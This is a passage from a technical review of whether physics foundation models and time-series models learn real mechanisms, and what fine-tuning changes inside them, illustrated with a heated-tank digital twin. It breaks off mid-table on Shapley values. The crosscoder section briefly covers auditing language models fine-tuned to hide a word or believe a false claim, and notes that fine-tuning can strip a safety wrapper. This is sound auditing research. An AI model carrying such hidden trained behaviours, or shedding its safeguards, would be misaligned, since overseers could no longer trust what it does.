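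Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as F = Gm₁m₂/r² for two masses a distance r apart. Given the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula, to five samples of its predictions. Each sample produced a different wrong formula, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five formulas leave out distance. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times when run on an oracle's predictions.

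The oracle's success shows that the search could have found the inverse-square law if the network's force predictions had obeyed it, so those predictions do not follow Newton's law. But the formulas hardly show that the network contains five laws of gravity. When predictions follow no simple law, many odd formulas fit them about equally badly, and the search may well return a different one for each sample. Vafa and colleagues say only that the network extrapolates as if it had built a separate law for each sample.

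The network again failed to recover the law when tested on an easier problem, with two bodies of similar mass and partly labelled trajectories.

This network was trained only on orbits, so it is a foundation model only in a narrow sense. A model pretrained on many kinds of physics, or on text that includes Newton's law, might behave differently. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of this on three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each of five solar systems, the prompt contained 450 positions and ten true forces, not labelled as forces. Most of the values the models filled in were poor. However, the models were not fine-tuned, and five solar systems are too few to show much about language models in general, let alone later ones.

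### Boards that allow the same moves

Vafa and colleagues ran the probe on two other problems with a known state. In the lattice problem, a marker steps left and right along a line of up to five positions. In Othello, players place discs on a board of 64 squares. The researchers pretrained five kinds of network to predict the next move, and in both problems the networks' top choices were legal at least 99% of the time.

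On the lattice problem, the scores were good for short lines and fell as the line grew longer. On Othello, the pretrained transformer scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards, while the same architecture without pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning to play legal Othello had not biased the transformer toward relying on the state of the board.

The networks seem to have tracked the set of legal moves more than the exact board. Different boards can allow the same legal moves, and the networks confused such boards more often than boards that allow different moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got details wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves.

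Training on the next reading also does little to make a network distinguish tanks A and D. Both sit at 50 °C, and the next reading is 50 °C in both as long as nobody touches the heater. If somebody cuts the heat, the clean tank falls to about 31 °C after 200 seconds and the fouled one to about 38 °C. A network trained on plant records with few such interventions will group the two tanks together.

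Pretraining can be useful even when the probe score is low. After further training to predict which player has more discs on the board, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that had not been pretrained. Across the five kinds of network, though, those with better probe scores tended to do better on new tasks of this sort.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

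Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues built and trained it, and that fairly small changes fix the problem. Kepler described planetary motion geometrically, with each planet following an ellipse, and Newton later explained it by forces. Liu and colleagues find that a transformer can learn either description.

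They begin with the 7,000 bins. The network starts with an unrelated random list of numbers for each bin, so nothing indicates that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. It has to discover the map of space from the data. Liu and colleagues took the network that Vafa and colleagues had released and looked for the directions in these lists that best matched the true coordinates. The match had an R² of about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clusters, and a network with so poor a map can hardly work out a distance, let alone an inverse-square force. In small experiments on sine waves, the error in the map followed

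$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33},$$

where D is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins. Halving the number of bins improves the map slightly more than doubling the data does.

Vafa and colleagues had also tried giving the network plain coordinates instead of bins, and found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues attribute this to small errors that feed back into later predictions until the simulated planet falls into the sun or flies off. They added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, plain coordinates worked better than bins at every dataset size they tried.

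Even then the network learned Kepler's description. The last change was to its context length, the number of past positions it receives. When the network received 100 positions, a linear readout of its activations recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When it received two, the readout recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9.

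There is a simple reason why two positions should have this effect. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{i+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_i - \mathbf{r}_{i-1} + \mathbf{a}_i\,\Delta t^2,$$

where **a** is the acceleration, or force per unit of mass. The first two terms are simple arithmetic on the inputs. The only thing left for the network to compute is the acceleration, so a network that predicts well from two positions more or less has to represent the force.

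The network with the longer context made more accurate forecasts but represented force less well. An engineer who compared only forecast errors would choose it. That would do no harm for an undisturbed planet, because the ellipse correctly describes its orbit. If a passing star disturbed the planet, the ellipse would no longer describe its orbit, but the force law would still hold. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network must learn the mechanism to predict accurately in situations far outside its training data.

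Vafa and colleagues test what a network does when it has to learn a new task from little data, while Liu and colleagues test whether a quantity can be read from its activations. A network could represent force very well and still fail to use it on a new task. Liu and colleagues also simplified the problem to one planet, a fixed sun and one strength of gravity, so their networks never had to infer a mass. They show that a general-purpose architecture can represent force under the right conditions, but not that a large pretrained model does. A time-series model that takes in hundreds of past readings is closer to their long-context network.

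To detect fouling, a twin of the tank would need a longer history than the short context provides. Just after fouling, two readings a second apart would differ by less than the noise of a thermometer precise to 0.1 °C.

### Whether fine-tuning spoils the test

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object to testing a model by fine-tuning it, because fine-tuning alters the network and may itself cause a bad result. They left pretrained networks unchanged and trained only a linear readout on the activations. For orbits, this recovered the inverse-square pattern in conditions outside the training data, with a correlation above 0.90. After fine-tuning, the correlation could fall to about 0.05. On their account, the fine-tuned network had discarded quantities that change along the orbit, such as distance and speed, and relied on constants such as mass.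 That would fit with the three formulas that contain masses but no distance.

Fine-tuning can also make a pretrained network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues' networks predicted a simulated supernova badly. After full fine-tuning, the average error on the star's internal energy was only about 18%, though with a wide spread. Someone who saw only that average might conclude that pretraining had succeeded.

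If their objection is right, the experiment by Vafa and colleagues is weaker evidence of what the base model had learned. The objection matters less for a digital twin, because the plant runs the fine-tuned network. If fine-tuning on plant records destroys a relationship that the base model had captured, the digital twin will lack it.

### Time-series models that copy

Orbit networks are toy models for research, but plants could use time-series models such as Chronos today. In *Context parroting*, Zhang and Gilpin (2025) compared several such models with a method that contains no physics. The method takes the last few readings, finds the earlier stretch of the record that most resembles them, and copies what came next. They tried it because Chronos often does much the same thing when it forecasts chaotic systems.

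They compared parroting with Chronos, Chronos Bolt, TimesFM, Time-MoE, Moirai and DynaMix, which was pretrained on chaotic systems. The test used simulated records of 135 chaotic systems. Without fine-tuning, each model received 512 readings and forecast the next 300. Parroting had a lower forecast error than every model and best reproduced the long-run shape of the motion. It used about a millionth of the computation that Chronos did.

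The results were closer on four more complicated systems. On a turbulent flow, Moirai (average error 0.382) and Time-MoE (0.394) did slightly better than parroting (0.403), although the differences were small compared with the spread. Moirai tied with parroting on a set of coupled oscillators. Parroting did best on heart recordings and on measurements from electronic circuits, where its error was 0.083, compared with 0.111 for Chronos. When the context was short, Chronos did better than parroting on the chaotic systems, apparently because it can continue a trend that has no earlier match.

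Zhang and Gilpin conclude that a model which cannot beat parroting has "arguably" failed to learn the physics. That seems fair for systems like these, which keep returning to similar conditions. But beating parroting doesn't show that a model has learned the physics, since it could do so by predicting trends better. TimesFM, Time-MoE and Chronos Bolt lost to parroting partly because their forecasts tended to flatten toward the average instead of continuing to oscillate.

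Researchers have found that a language model's forecasts of a physical system improve steadily as it receives more context. This does not by itself show that the model is working out the dynamics, because Zhang and Gilpin show that pure copying improves in the same way. If L is the length of the context and d measures how many dimensions the system's motion fills, the error of the next forecast falls roughly as L^(−1/d), because a longer record contains closer matches. With d = 2, four times as much context halves the error.

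Copying past records could give a wrong forecast for the tank if its wall fouls. In this example, the records come from a clean tank, and one begins when an operator raises the heater power from 60 to 90 kW. The temperature starts at 50 °C, climbs at first by 0.075 °C per second, and levels off at 65 °C. Later the wall fouls while the heater stays at 60 kW. The temperature again starts at 50 °C and climbs at the same initial rate, and after a minute the two curves are only about 0.3 °C apart. A model that receives only temperatures and copies the closest match will forecast 65 °C, but the tank will settle at 80 °C.

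Zhang and Gilpin recommend tests that a model cannot pass by copying, such as inferring an unmeasured parameter or forecasting a kind of behaviour absent from the record. A test on UA in a newly fouled tank would cover both. Their experiments used the base models as supplied, so they don't show whether fine-tuning on one plant's data would stop the copying.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

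Weather models allow a more direct test of extrapolation, because researchers can remove the strongest storms from the training data and check whether the model can still predict them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, an AI weather model, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

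They prepared five versions of the weather record for 1979 to 2015. The first was complete. The second left out every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which removes roughly the Category 3 to 5 cyclones. The third, a control, left out the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. The last two left out the strong storms from only one region, the North Atlantic in one version and the western Pacific in the other. They trained five networks on each version and tested all 25 on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

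The networks trained on strong storms forecast the 20 test storms fairly well, though their forecasts were somewhat too weak. The networks trained without strong storms predicted that a storm would deepen at first, then deepen more slowly near the 988 hPa limit of their training data and barely go below 980. If the storm was already past that limit when the forecast began, they predicted that it would weaken. They forecast that Hurricane Lee would be a Category 3 storm in 2023, but it reached Category 5. Nothing in the output would have warned a forecaster of the error.

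These same networks were about as accurate as the others on ordinary weather, on weaker cyclones, and on the paths of strong ones. The control networks did well, so the shortage of data cannot explain the failure. This is the clearest evidence in the area that a model can have a good average score and still fail to extrapolate, and it comes from an architecture that people have used for real forecasts.

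The networks whose training data lacked strong storms in only one region did much better and predicted intensification there, evidently because they had learned from storms elsewhere. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, a study of Dubai's record rainfall in 2024, calls this "translocation" to distinguish it from extrapolation. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics remained in all the training sets but did not help with tropical cyclones, which have similarly low pressures but different physics. For a plant, this suggests that records from a similar tank that has fouled badly may be more useful than any quantity of records from a clean one.

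Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical relationship. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the inward pressure force in a cyclone approximately balances the centrifugal and Coriolis forces. In the forecasts, this balance failed within about 200 km of the storm's centre, even for the networks trained on all the data, which forecast the strength of severe storms fairly well.

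The study covers one model, and its authors extend the conclusion to others by judgement alone. Tests on real events suggest the same. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than conventional models overall but did worse on the rare storms that turn abruptly. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* states its result in its title.

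Newer models have done better. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, used 178 cyclones to test three AI systems that each produce many possible forecasts instead of one. The best of them, FGN, forecast the storm's location better than the European Centre's physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms they scored in 2025, but the winds it forecast were still too weak. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* introduces WeatherNext Cyclones, which its developers trained partly on a database of past cyclones. They report that its track and intensity forecasts for storms from 2023 to 2025 were as accurate as those that leading operational models made at least a day later.

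These results weaken the claim that AI models are bad at forecasting severe storms. They don't contradict Sun and colleagues, because the training data still included severe storms. A test on years outside the training data shows that a model can forecast new storms of familiar strength. Removing the severe storms from the training data tests whether it can also forecast storms stronger than those it was trained on.

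Stronger cyclones have lower central pressure, so Chalumeau and colleagues also looked at how wind and pressure vary together. The rank correlation between the two was −0.83 in FGN's forecasts and −0.88 in the reference data. FGN's developers trained it to get each variable right separately, so it picked up the relationship without being directly rewarded for it. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that a realistic correlation does not show that the model has learned the mechanism behind it.

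They also found that, even after fine-tuning, FGN's storms were closer in strength to those in its pretraining data than to those in its fine-tuning data. Its developers had pretrained it on a reconstruction of past weather in which cyclones are too weak, then fine-tuned it on operational data with stronger ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but a plant owner should consider that fine-tuning may leave some of the base model's errors in place.

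She can run a small version of the experiment by Sun and colleagues. She would leave the records of heaviest fouling out of the fine-tuning data, then check whether the forecasts for those periods level off too low. Accurate forecasts would support extrapolating from moderate to heavy fouling, but not to fouling worse than any on record.

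## What does fine-tuning change inside the model?

Fine-tuning can change a model very little or a great deal. After fine-tuning, the weather model FGN still forecast storms closer in strength to those in its pretraining data than to those in its fine-tuning data. The orbit network changed much more, and its force predictions for unfamiliar systems became nearly useless. An engineer who knew what fine-tuning had changed in her twin could focus her inspection there and rely on earlier studies of the base model for the rest. How realistic this is depends partly on which weights fine-tuning can change.

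### Three ways to fine-tune

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. A single weight matrix in a large model may hold 4096 × 4096 numbers, about 16.8 million, and the model has many such matrices. The method does not determine where the important changes will fall, so an inspector has to search the whole network.

A second method freezes the base model and trains only a new output layer on its activations. If an activation holds 512 numbers, a layer that turns it into one temperature has only 512 weights and a constant to learn. The activations for any given input don't change, so whatever an auditor already knows about them still holds. But the new layer can only use information the activations contain. If they contain nothing about how fast the tank is losing heat, no output layer can recover it.

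Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, lies between the two. It leaves the original matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 8, B is 4096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4096. Training adjusts 2 × 4096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers instead of 16,777,216, or 1/256 as many.

When the layer receives an activation x, the added part contributes B(Ax). A takes eight readings of x along eight directions, and B turns each reading into a push along some direction in the output. A rank-1 example with two-number activations shows the mechanism. Let A be the row (0.6, 0.8) and B the column (1, −0.5). The activation (3, 1) has a reading of 2.6 along A, so the update adds (2.6, −1.3) to the layer's output. Multiplied out, the update is

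$$BA = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.3 & -0.4 \end{pmatrix},$$

so all four weights have changed, although the update takes only one reading.

An engineer can easily store such an update, compare it with last month's, or remove it, but understanding it is harder. The eight directions have no labels, and they are partly arbitrary. For any invertible 8 by 8 matrix M, the pair BM and M⁻¹A gives exactly the same product as B and A, so training could have ended with either pair. What a reading along one of these directions means also depends on what the earlier layers put into x, and its effect depends on what the later layers do with the result. A low rank does not limit the size of the effect, since training can make the numbers in A and B large.

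### Reuse, wrappers and new mechanisms

Researchers have proposed different accounts of what the changed weights do. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain et al. (2023) concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It typically adds a small transformation on top of them, which they call a "wrapper", that creates the illusion that they have changed. When they fine-tuned a model again on a task where a wrapped capability was useful, the model began using it again after only a few training steps.

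Prakash and colleagues (2024) put more weight on reuse. They found that fine-tuning enhances circuits the model already has, according to the summary in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025). A circuit is a set of connected parts that together perform a task. The remaining possibility is that fine-tuning builds mechanisms the base model lacked.

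The kind of change fine-tuning makes affects what an auditor of the tank's twin needs to check. The base model may already track how quickly a series approaches its final value, and fine-tuning may make the forecasts rely on this more heavily. In that case, an audit of the base model would mostly still apply to the twin. Alternatively, the twin may make the same forecast as before, with a late layer correcting it toward temperatures that the plant has recorded. The auditor would then need to know when the correction fails. If the twin has developed its own measure of fouling, the auditor most needs to check that measure, and studies of the base model can't help with it.

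*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites recent evidence that existing fine-tuning methods mainly make "shallow edits" to what the base model already contains. Minder and colleagues are more cautious, saying that conclusive evidence is still lacking and that much of the earlier work studied toy models or one circuit at a time.

The choice of task may also favour reuse, because a model that already does a task fairly well must already have some mechanism for it. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) therefore uses mathematical tasks that pretrained language models do badly but much better after fine-tuning, and traces the circuits at successive stages of training. For a task that combined several subtasks, the circuit was roughly the union of the subtasks' circuits. This suggests that a fine-tuned model can build a skill from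 smaller ones, but it does not show whether the base model already had those smaller skills.

### Two physics models before and after fine-tuning

These accounts come largely from work on language models and small artificial tasks. At least two studies have examined the internals of physics models before and after fine-tuning.

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, examined PolarBERT, a transformer for IceCube, the detector in the Antarctic ice that records flashes of light from neutrinos. Its developers had pretrained it on records of these flashes and then fine-tuned the whole network to predict the direction a neutrino came from. A linear readout of the activations recovered the total charge, a measure of how much light the detector caught, with an R² of 0.997 before fine-tuning and 0.960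 after. Readouts of an event's depth and radius in the detector worked about equally well before and after.

The model already encoded these quantities before fine-tuning, which slightly weakened its encoding of one of them, total charge. The high starting figure for total charge is unsurprising because pretraining had explicitly taught the model to report it. After fine-tuning, the share of the variation that the readout misses rose more than tenfold, from 0.3% to 4%. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues point out that nothing in the fine-tuning objective protects information that the new task does not need. Similarly, a twin fine-tuned only to forecast temperature could lose information about a flow rate that engineers later want for diagnosing a fault.

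The orbit network changed more. Internò and colleagues compared its layers before and after full fine-tuning on a small set of force values. Activations in the early layers hardly changed, with similarity scores close to 1. In the deeper layers, the weights moved by only about 10% of their overall size, but this was enough to reduce the similarity of the activations to below 0.2.

The evidence that the network discarded speed and distance but kept mass comes from the neurons whose weights changed most, where the strongest correlation with speed or distance dropped by about 0.15. Internò and colleagues call this erasure, which seems too strong, because the quantities may still be encoded in other neurons or spread across many of them. The formula that symbolic regression extracted from the fine-tuned network's output even contains the distance, though in a form that makes no physical sense.

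The paper attributes this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which the star's mass was always the same, although it had varied widely in pretraining. When only the last layer was trained, the force predictions for unfamiliar systems had a correlation of 0.65 with the truth, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. A linear readout of the untouched network did better than both. This is some reason to prefer methods that change less of the network when a plant has little data, although one network on one task isn't enough to establish a general rule.

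Neither result fits the wrapper account neatly, because a wrapper should leave the underlying model intact. But neither study ran Jain and colleagues' test, which is to train the model a little further and see whether the lost quantity returns.

### Comparing two models on the same inputs

Both studies began with quantities that the researchers could name. Researchers use model diffing to look for what fine-tuning changed without starting from a list of candidates. They run the base and fine-tuned models on the same inputs and compare their activations, which are long lists of numbers. The simplest method is to subtract one list from the other. This makes sense because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so a given position usually plays a similar role in both lists. However, the result is another long list of numbers that still has to be interpreted.

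A crosscoder makes the comparison easier to read. It extends the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites one model's activations as a combination of a few features, to two models with one shared set of features. Leaving out a constant for each model, it approximates the two activations as

$$h^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{ft}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{ft}}.$$

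Here f_j is the strength of feature j on the given input, and it is the same for both models. Each feature has two directions, one for each model. If a feature is of no use in reconstructing the base model's activations, its base direction should shrink to nothing. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions with the score

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{ft}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{ft}}\rVert,\ \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right).$$

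A score of 0.5 means the two directions are equally long. Minder and colleagues count a feature as belonging only to the fine-tuned model if it scores above 0.9, and only to the base model if it scores below 0.1. For example, the tank's twin might have a feature that becomes active when the wall is fouled, and its direction might have a length of 2 in the twin and 0.1 in the base model. The feature would score 0.975, and the engineer would conclude that the twin learned about fouling from her records.

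### Features that only look new

She could be wrong, because early crosscoders had a flaw that makes old features look new. To keep the number of active features small, their training adds a penalty (known as L1) that grows with the length of both directions. Take a single feature with a strength of 1, whose true size is 1 in the twin and 0.2 in the base model. For each model, training in effect picks the length d that minimises

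$$(c - d)^2 + \lambda d,$$

where c is the true size and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The best choice is d = c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.5, the length is 0.75 for the twin and zero for the base model. The feature gets a score of 1, as if it were entirely new, although the base model had it all along at a fifth of the strength. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

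They also describe latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into separate features for the two models. The penalty can be the same as for a single shared feature, so training does not discourage the split. They found pairs of features with the same direction, one apparently exclusive to the base model and the other to the fine-tuned one.

To see how much this matters, Minder and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, with the version fine-tuned for chat. A crosscoder trained with the old penalty marked 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but tests showed that most of them also helped to explain the base model's activations. They then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of inputs and doesn't penalise length. Most of the features it marked as exclusive were exclusive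 by the same test.

Minder and colleagues next tested whether the features affect the model's behaviour. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predicted words still differed from the chat model's own. Adding all the features closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the first nine tokens. Of the 3,176 highest-scoring BatchTopK features, the higher-scoring half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens, and the lower-scoring half closed 6%. With the older crosscoder, the score did not identify the features that mattered.

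Over full responses, the part of the activations that even the better crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than all its features did. An auditor who read only the features would therefore overlook much of what fine-tuning had changed. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different inputs. An auditor can use it to find features worth examining, but not to determine whether fine-tuning reuses old mechanisms or builds new ones.

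*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents a later design for comparing models with different architectures. It reserves a group of features for each model and a third group for what they share. A plant might want this when its supplier replaces the base model with an unrelated one, and simply subtracting one model from the other no longer makes sense.

### Narrow fine-tuning leaves a trace

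Chat training changes a language model's behaviour on almost every input. Fine-tuning on one plant's records makes a narrower change, and standard crosscoders do poorly on narrow changes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, explain that a rare or small change hardly affects the overall reconstruction error, so the crosscoder uses its limited number of active features for what the two models have in common. Their version also trains features to predict the difference between the two models' activations, and it reserves 80% of the feature set for differences.

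Researchers tested a newer crosscoder design on ten language models that other researchers had fine-tuned in narrow ways, such as to treat a false claim as true or to hide a particular word. In all ten, they found features that changed the trained behaviour when strengthened or weakened. Earlier crosscoder designs did not yield features with comparable effects.

The Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as a much simpler method from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025). The researchers averaged the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations over the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. They translated the average into related words and also added it to the activations to see what the model would then write. A language-model agent given this material identified the broad purpose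 of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only question the models, up to 50 times.

The researchers suspect overfitting. The fine-tuning examples all share a theme, so a model can lower its training error by representing that theme whatever the input. When they removed this constant signal, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data, and two of the three they tested did better on ordinary text.

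Records from a single tank also share a theme. An engineer could run the base model and the twin on records from unrelated equipment and average the difference in their activations. She couldn't translate that average into words, but she could add it to the activations and see how the forecast changed. If it pulled every series toward 50 °C, the twin would be applying patterns from her tank to conditions where they don't hold.

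Finding no traces of fine-tuning would be weaker evidence, because ordinary chat training left few detectable traces and mixing in an equal amount of pretraining data hid most of the traces of narrow fine-tuning. The 91% is how often the agent identified the subject of the training data, which a plant's owner already knows. It is harder to find out what relationship the twin has learned between the heater and the temperature.

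The experiments with crosscoders and averaged differences all used language models, so their success rates may not carry over to a model of a plant. The two physics studies used readouts and similarity scores to compare the models before and after fine-tuning. *Physics Steering* (2025) describes the internals of foundation models trained on scientific data as largely unexplored. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) observes that interpretability research interprets the model and not the world, so even a perfect account of what changed in the twin would still have to be checked against the tank.

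### Behaviour inherited from the base model

A twin's base model has usually learned from data on many systems besides the plant. *Sparse probes and murky physics* (2026) examines Walrus, a 1.3-billion-parameter model pretrained on nineteen physical scenarios, from astrophysics and plasmas to acoustics. Fine-tuning Walrus on the flow of coolant through a pipe would start from weights that were also trained to predict plasmas. Much of this pretraining may help, since different fluids have a lot in common. The risk is that an unusual plant state resembles something in the pretraining data that follows different rules.

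The tank's base model might have been trained on thousands of temperature records from buildings, most of which cool down at night. Because the tank runs around the clock, fine-tuning would suppress the nightly dip in the forecasts. If it did so with a wrapper, the dip might return when the input is unfamiliar, for instance after a gap in the sensor record. Tests on normal operation would not reveal the problem. The example goes beyond the evidence from Jain and colleagues, who revived wrapped capabilities by further training, not by unusual inputs.

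Model diffing is poorly suited to finding behaviour the twin inherited from the base model, because it identifies differences between the two models and inherited behaviour is present in both. To find such behaviour, the engineer would have to study the base model, if its supplier gives her enough access.

### Shortcuts learned from a few faults

Ali and colleagues note that engineers often lack a large, balanced and high-quality dataset for their system. Faults are the hardest part to balance because a well-run plant has few of them. Taking a reading every minute produces 525,600 readings a year. If the tank fouled three times that year, for two hours each time before someone cleaned the wall, 360 of those readings (0.07%) would show a fouled tank.

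A network could ignore these readings with almost no increase in its overall error. If its forecasts were perfect for the rest of the year and wrong by 10 °C throughout the three episodes, its root-mean-square error for the year would be about 0.26 °C. Giving the fault records more weight in training would make the network use them, but the three episodes may have more in common than fouling. If, for example, a spare thermometer that reads half a degree high was in use during all three, the network could learn to recognise the thermometer instead of the fouling and still handle all three episodes correctly.

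Looking inside the twin might not expose the mistake. A crosscoder might show a new feature active in exactly the three episodes, and the engineer would naturally label it "fouling". To separate the two explanations, she needs a record of either a fouled tank with the normal thermometer or a clean tank with the spare one. She could produce the clean-tank record in an afternoon.

The crosscoder might also miss the feature entirely. According to Kassem and colleagues, standard crosscoders miss changes that contribute little to the total error, and a feature that matters for only 360 of half a million readings contributes very little. The imbalance that lets the twin miss faults can therefore make the crosscoder miss them too. She could correct for this by training the crosscoder on a sample with far more fault records than the plant's history contains.

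### Updates that outdate an audit

Everything an auditor learns about the activations describes one version of the weights. If a tuner updates the twin every night, as Ali and colleagues envisage, her findings start to go out of date immediately. In the orbit network, a 10% change in the weights of the deeper layers was enough to make the activations there barely recognisable. A probe that read UA correctly from last month's activations could return a wrong value from this month's that is plausible enough to go unnoticed.

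Changes can also accumulate even when no single update looks alarming. If the tuner trains a new rank-8 update each night and merges it into the weights, the sum of n updates can have a rank of up to 8n. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, the total change could reach full rank after 512 nights, or about 17 months, and be no simpler in form than the result of full fine-tuning. A tuner that keeps adjusting the same A and B avoids this, because the total change never exceeds rank 8. The auditor can also subtract that change at any time to recover the original model.

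Later training may also undo earlier training. Jain and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on a superficially unrelated task can unintentionally remove a safety wrapper. If a twin learned to forecast overheating from a special set of fault records, several months of updates on uneventful operation might weaken that ability without making its everyday forecasts less accurate. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, tracking chosen quantities during fine-tuning so that engineers could notice when one starts to fade.

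Freezing the base model and updating only the output layer removes part of the problem, because the activations no longer change, but the output layer can still change how it uses them. In the neutrino model, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues removed a feature that responds to bright, clean events, and the average error in the predicted direction changed by only 0.03°, about as much as when they removed unrelated features. They then trained a second output network on the same frozen activations to predict the size of the directional error. Removing the same feature now raised the predicted error by about a third. An auditor who had dismissed the feature as unused would need to re-examine it.

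## What do feature attributions and the model's own explanations reveal?

An engineer can start on the first audit question, which inputs drive a prediction, without looking at the model's activations. Attribution methods score how much each input contributed to one output, using only the model's outputs or gradients. If the tank's twin receives one temperature and one heater setting a minute for half an hour, each forecast gets sixty scores. A twin based on a language model can also give its reason in a sentence. Both kinds of explanation are easy to get, but neither directly shows how the model computed its forecast.

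### Sensitivity and integrated gradients

The simplest score is the sensitivity, which is the slope of the output f with respect to one input while the others stay fixed:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

In the tank's heat balance, the final temperature is T = 20 + Q/UA, so its sensitivity to heater power is 1/UA. This sensitivity is 0.5 °C per kW for a clean wall and 1 °C per kW when fouling has halved UA. A network that learned the clean-wall formula T = 20 + Q/2 would have a sensitivity of 0.5 °C per kW in both cases. An engineer who knows that the wall is fouled could catch this error by computing the network's sensitivity, or by raising the heater setting slightly and comparing the two forecasts.

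A slope describes only how the output changes near a given input. Suppose an alarm score stays at 0 up to 100 °C, rises linearly to 1 at 120 °C, and stays at 1 above that. At 130 °C the slope with respect to temperature is zero, even though temperature alone caused the alarm.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to deal with this problem. The method picks a baseline input x′ for comparison, moves from it to the actual input x in a straight line, and adds up the slopes along the way:

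$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

With a baseline of 50 °C, the path to 130 °C covers 80 degrees. The slope is 1/20 for a quarter of the path and zero elsewhere, so the temperature's score is 80 × 1/20 × 1/4 = 1. The scores for all the inputs add up to the difference between the outputs at x and the baseline x′, a property called completeness.

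The score depends a lot on the baseline. With a baseline of 125 °C, the temperature would get a score of 0 for the same alarm, because the alarm is already at its maximum there. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that many implementations use a baseline of all zeros. For an image model, that is a black picture, but for the tank it could mean oil at 0 °C, which never appears in the records.

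### Shapley values and two thermometers

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are inputs. They join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the output when it joins. Since the credit depends on who joined earlier, the method averages over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\big[v(S_R \cup \{i\}) - v(S_R)\big].$$

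R is one of the n! orders of the inputs, S_R is the set of inputs that come before input i in R, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. Sixty inputs have about 8 × 10⁸¹ orders, so software such as SHAP has to estimate the average.

The formula does not specify what v should assume about inputs that are not yet known. Suppose the tank has two thermometers that have always agreed. The model receives each reading as a deviation from its average, so each input has a mean of zero. The model, f = 2x₁, ignores the second thermometer, but nobody could tell this from its forecasts alone. Both inputs are now 3, so the output is 6.

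One version of v fixes the known reading and draws the unknown one from the records, ignoring the correlation between them. The other version uses that correlation to infer the unknown reading from the known one.

| Known readings | v if the correlation is broken | v if the correlation is kept |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 3 | 6 | 6 |
| x₂ = 3 | 0 | 6 |
| both | 6 | 6 |

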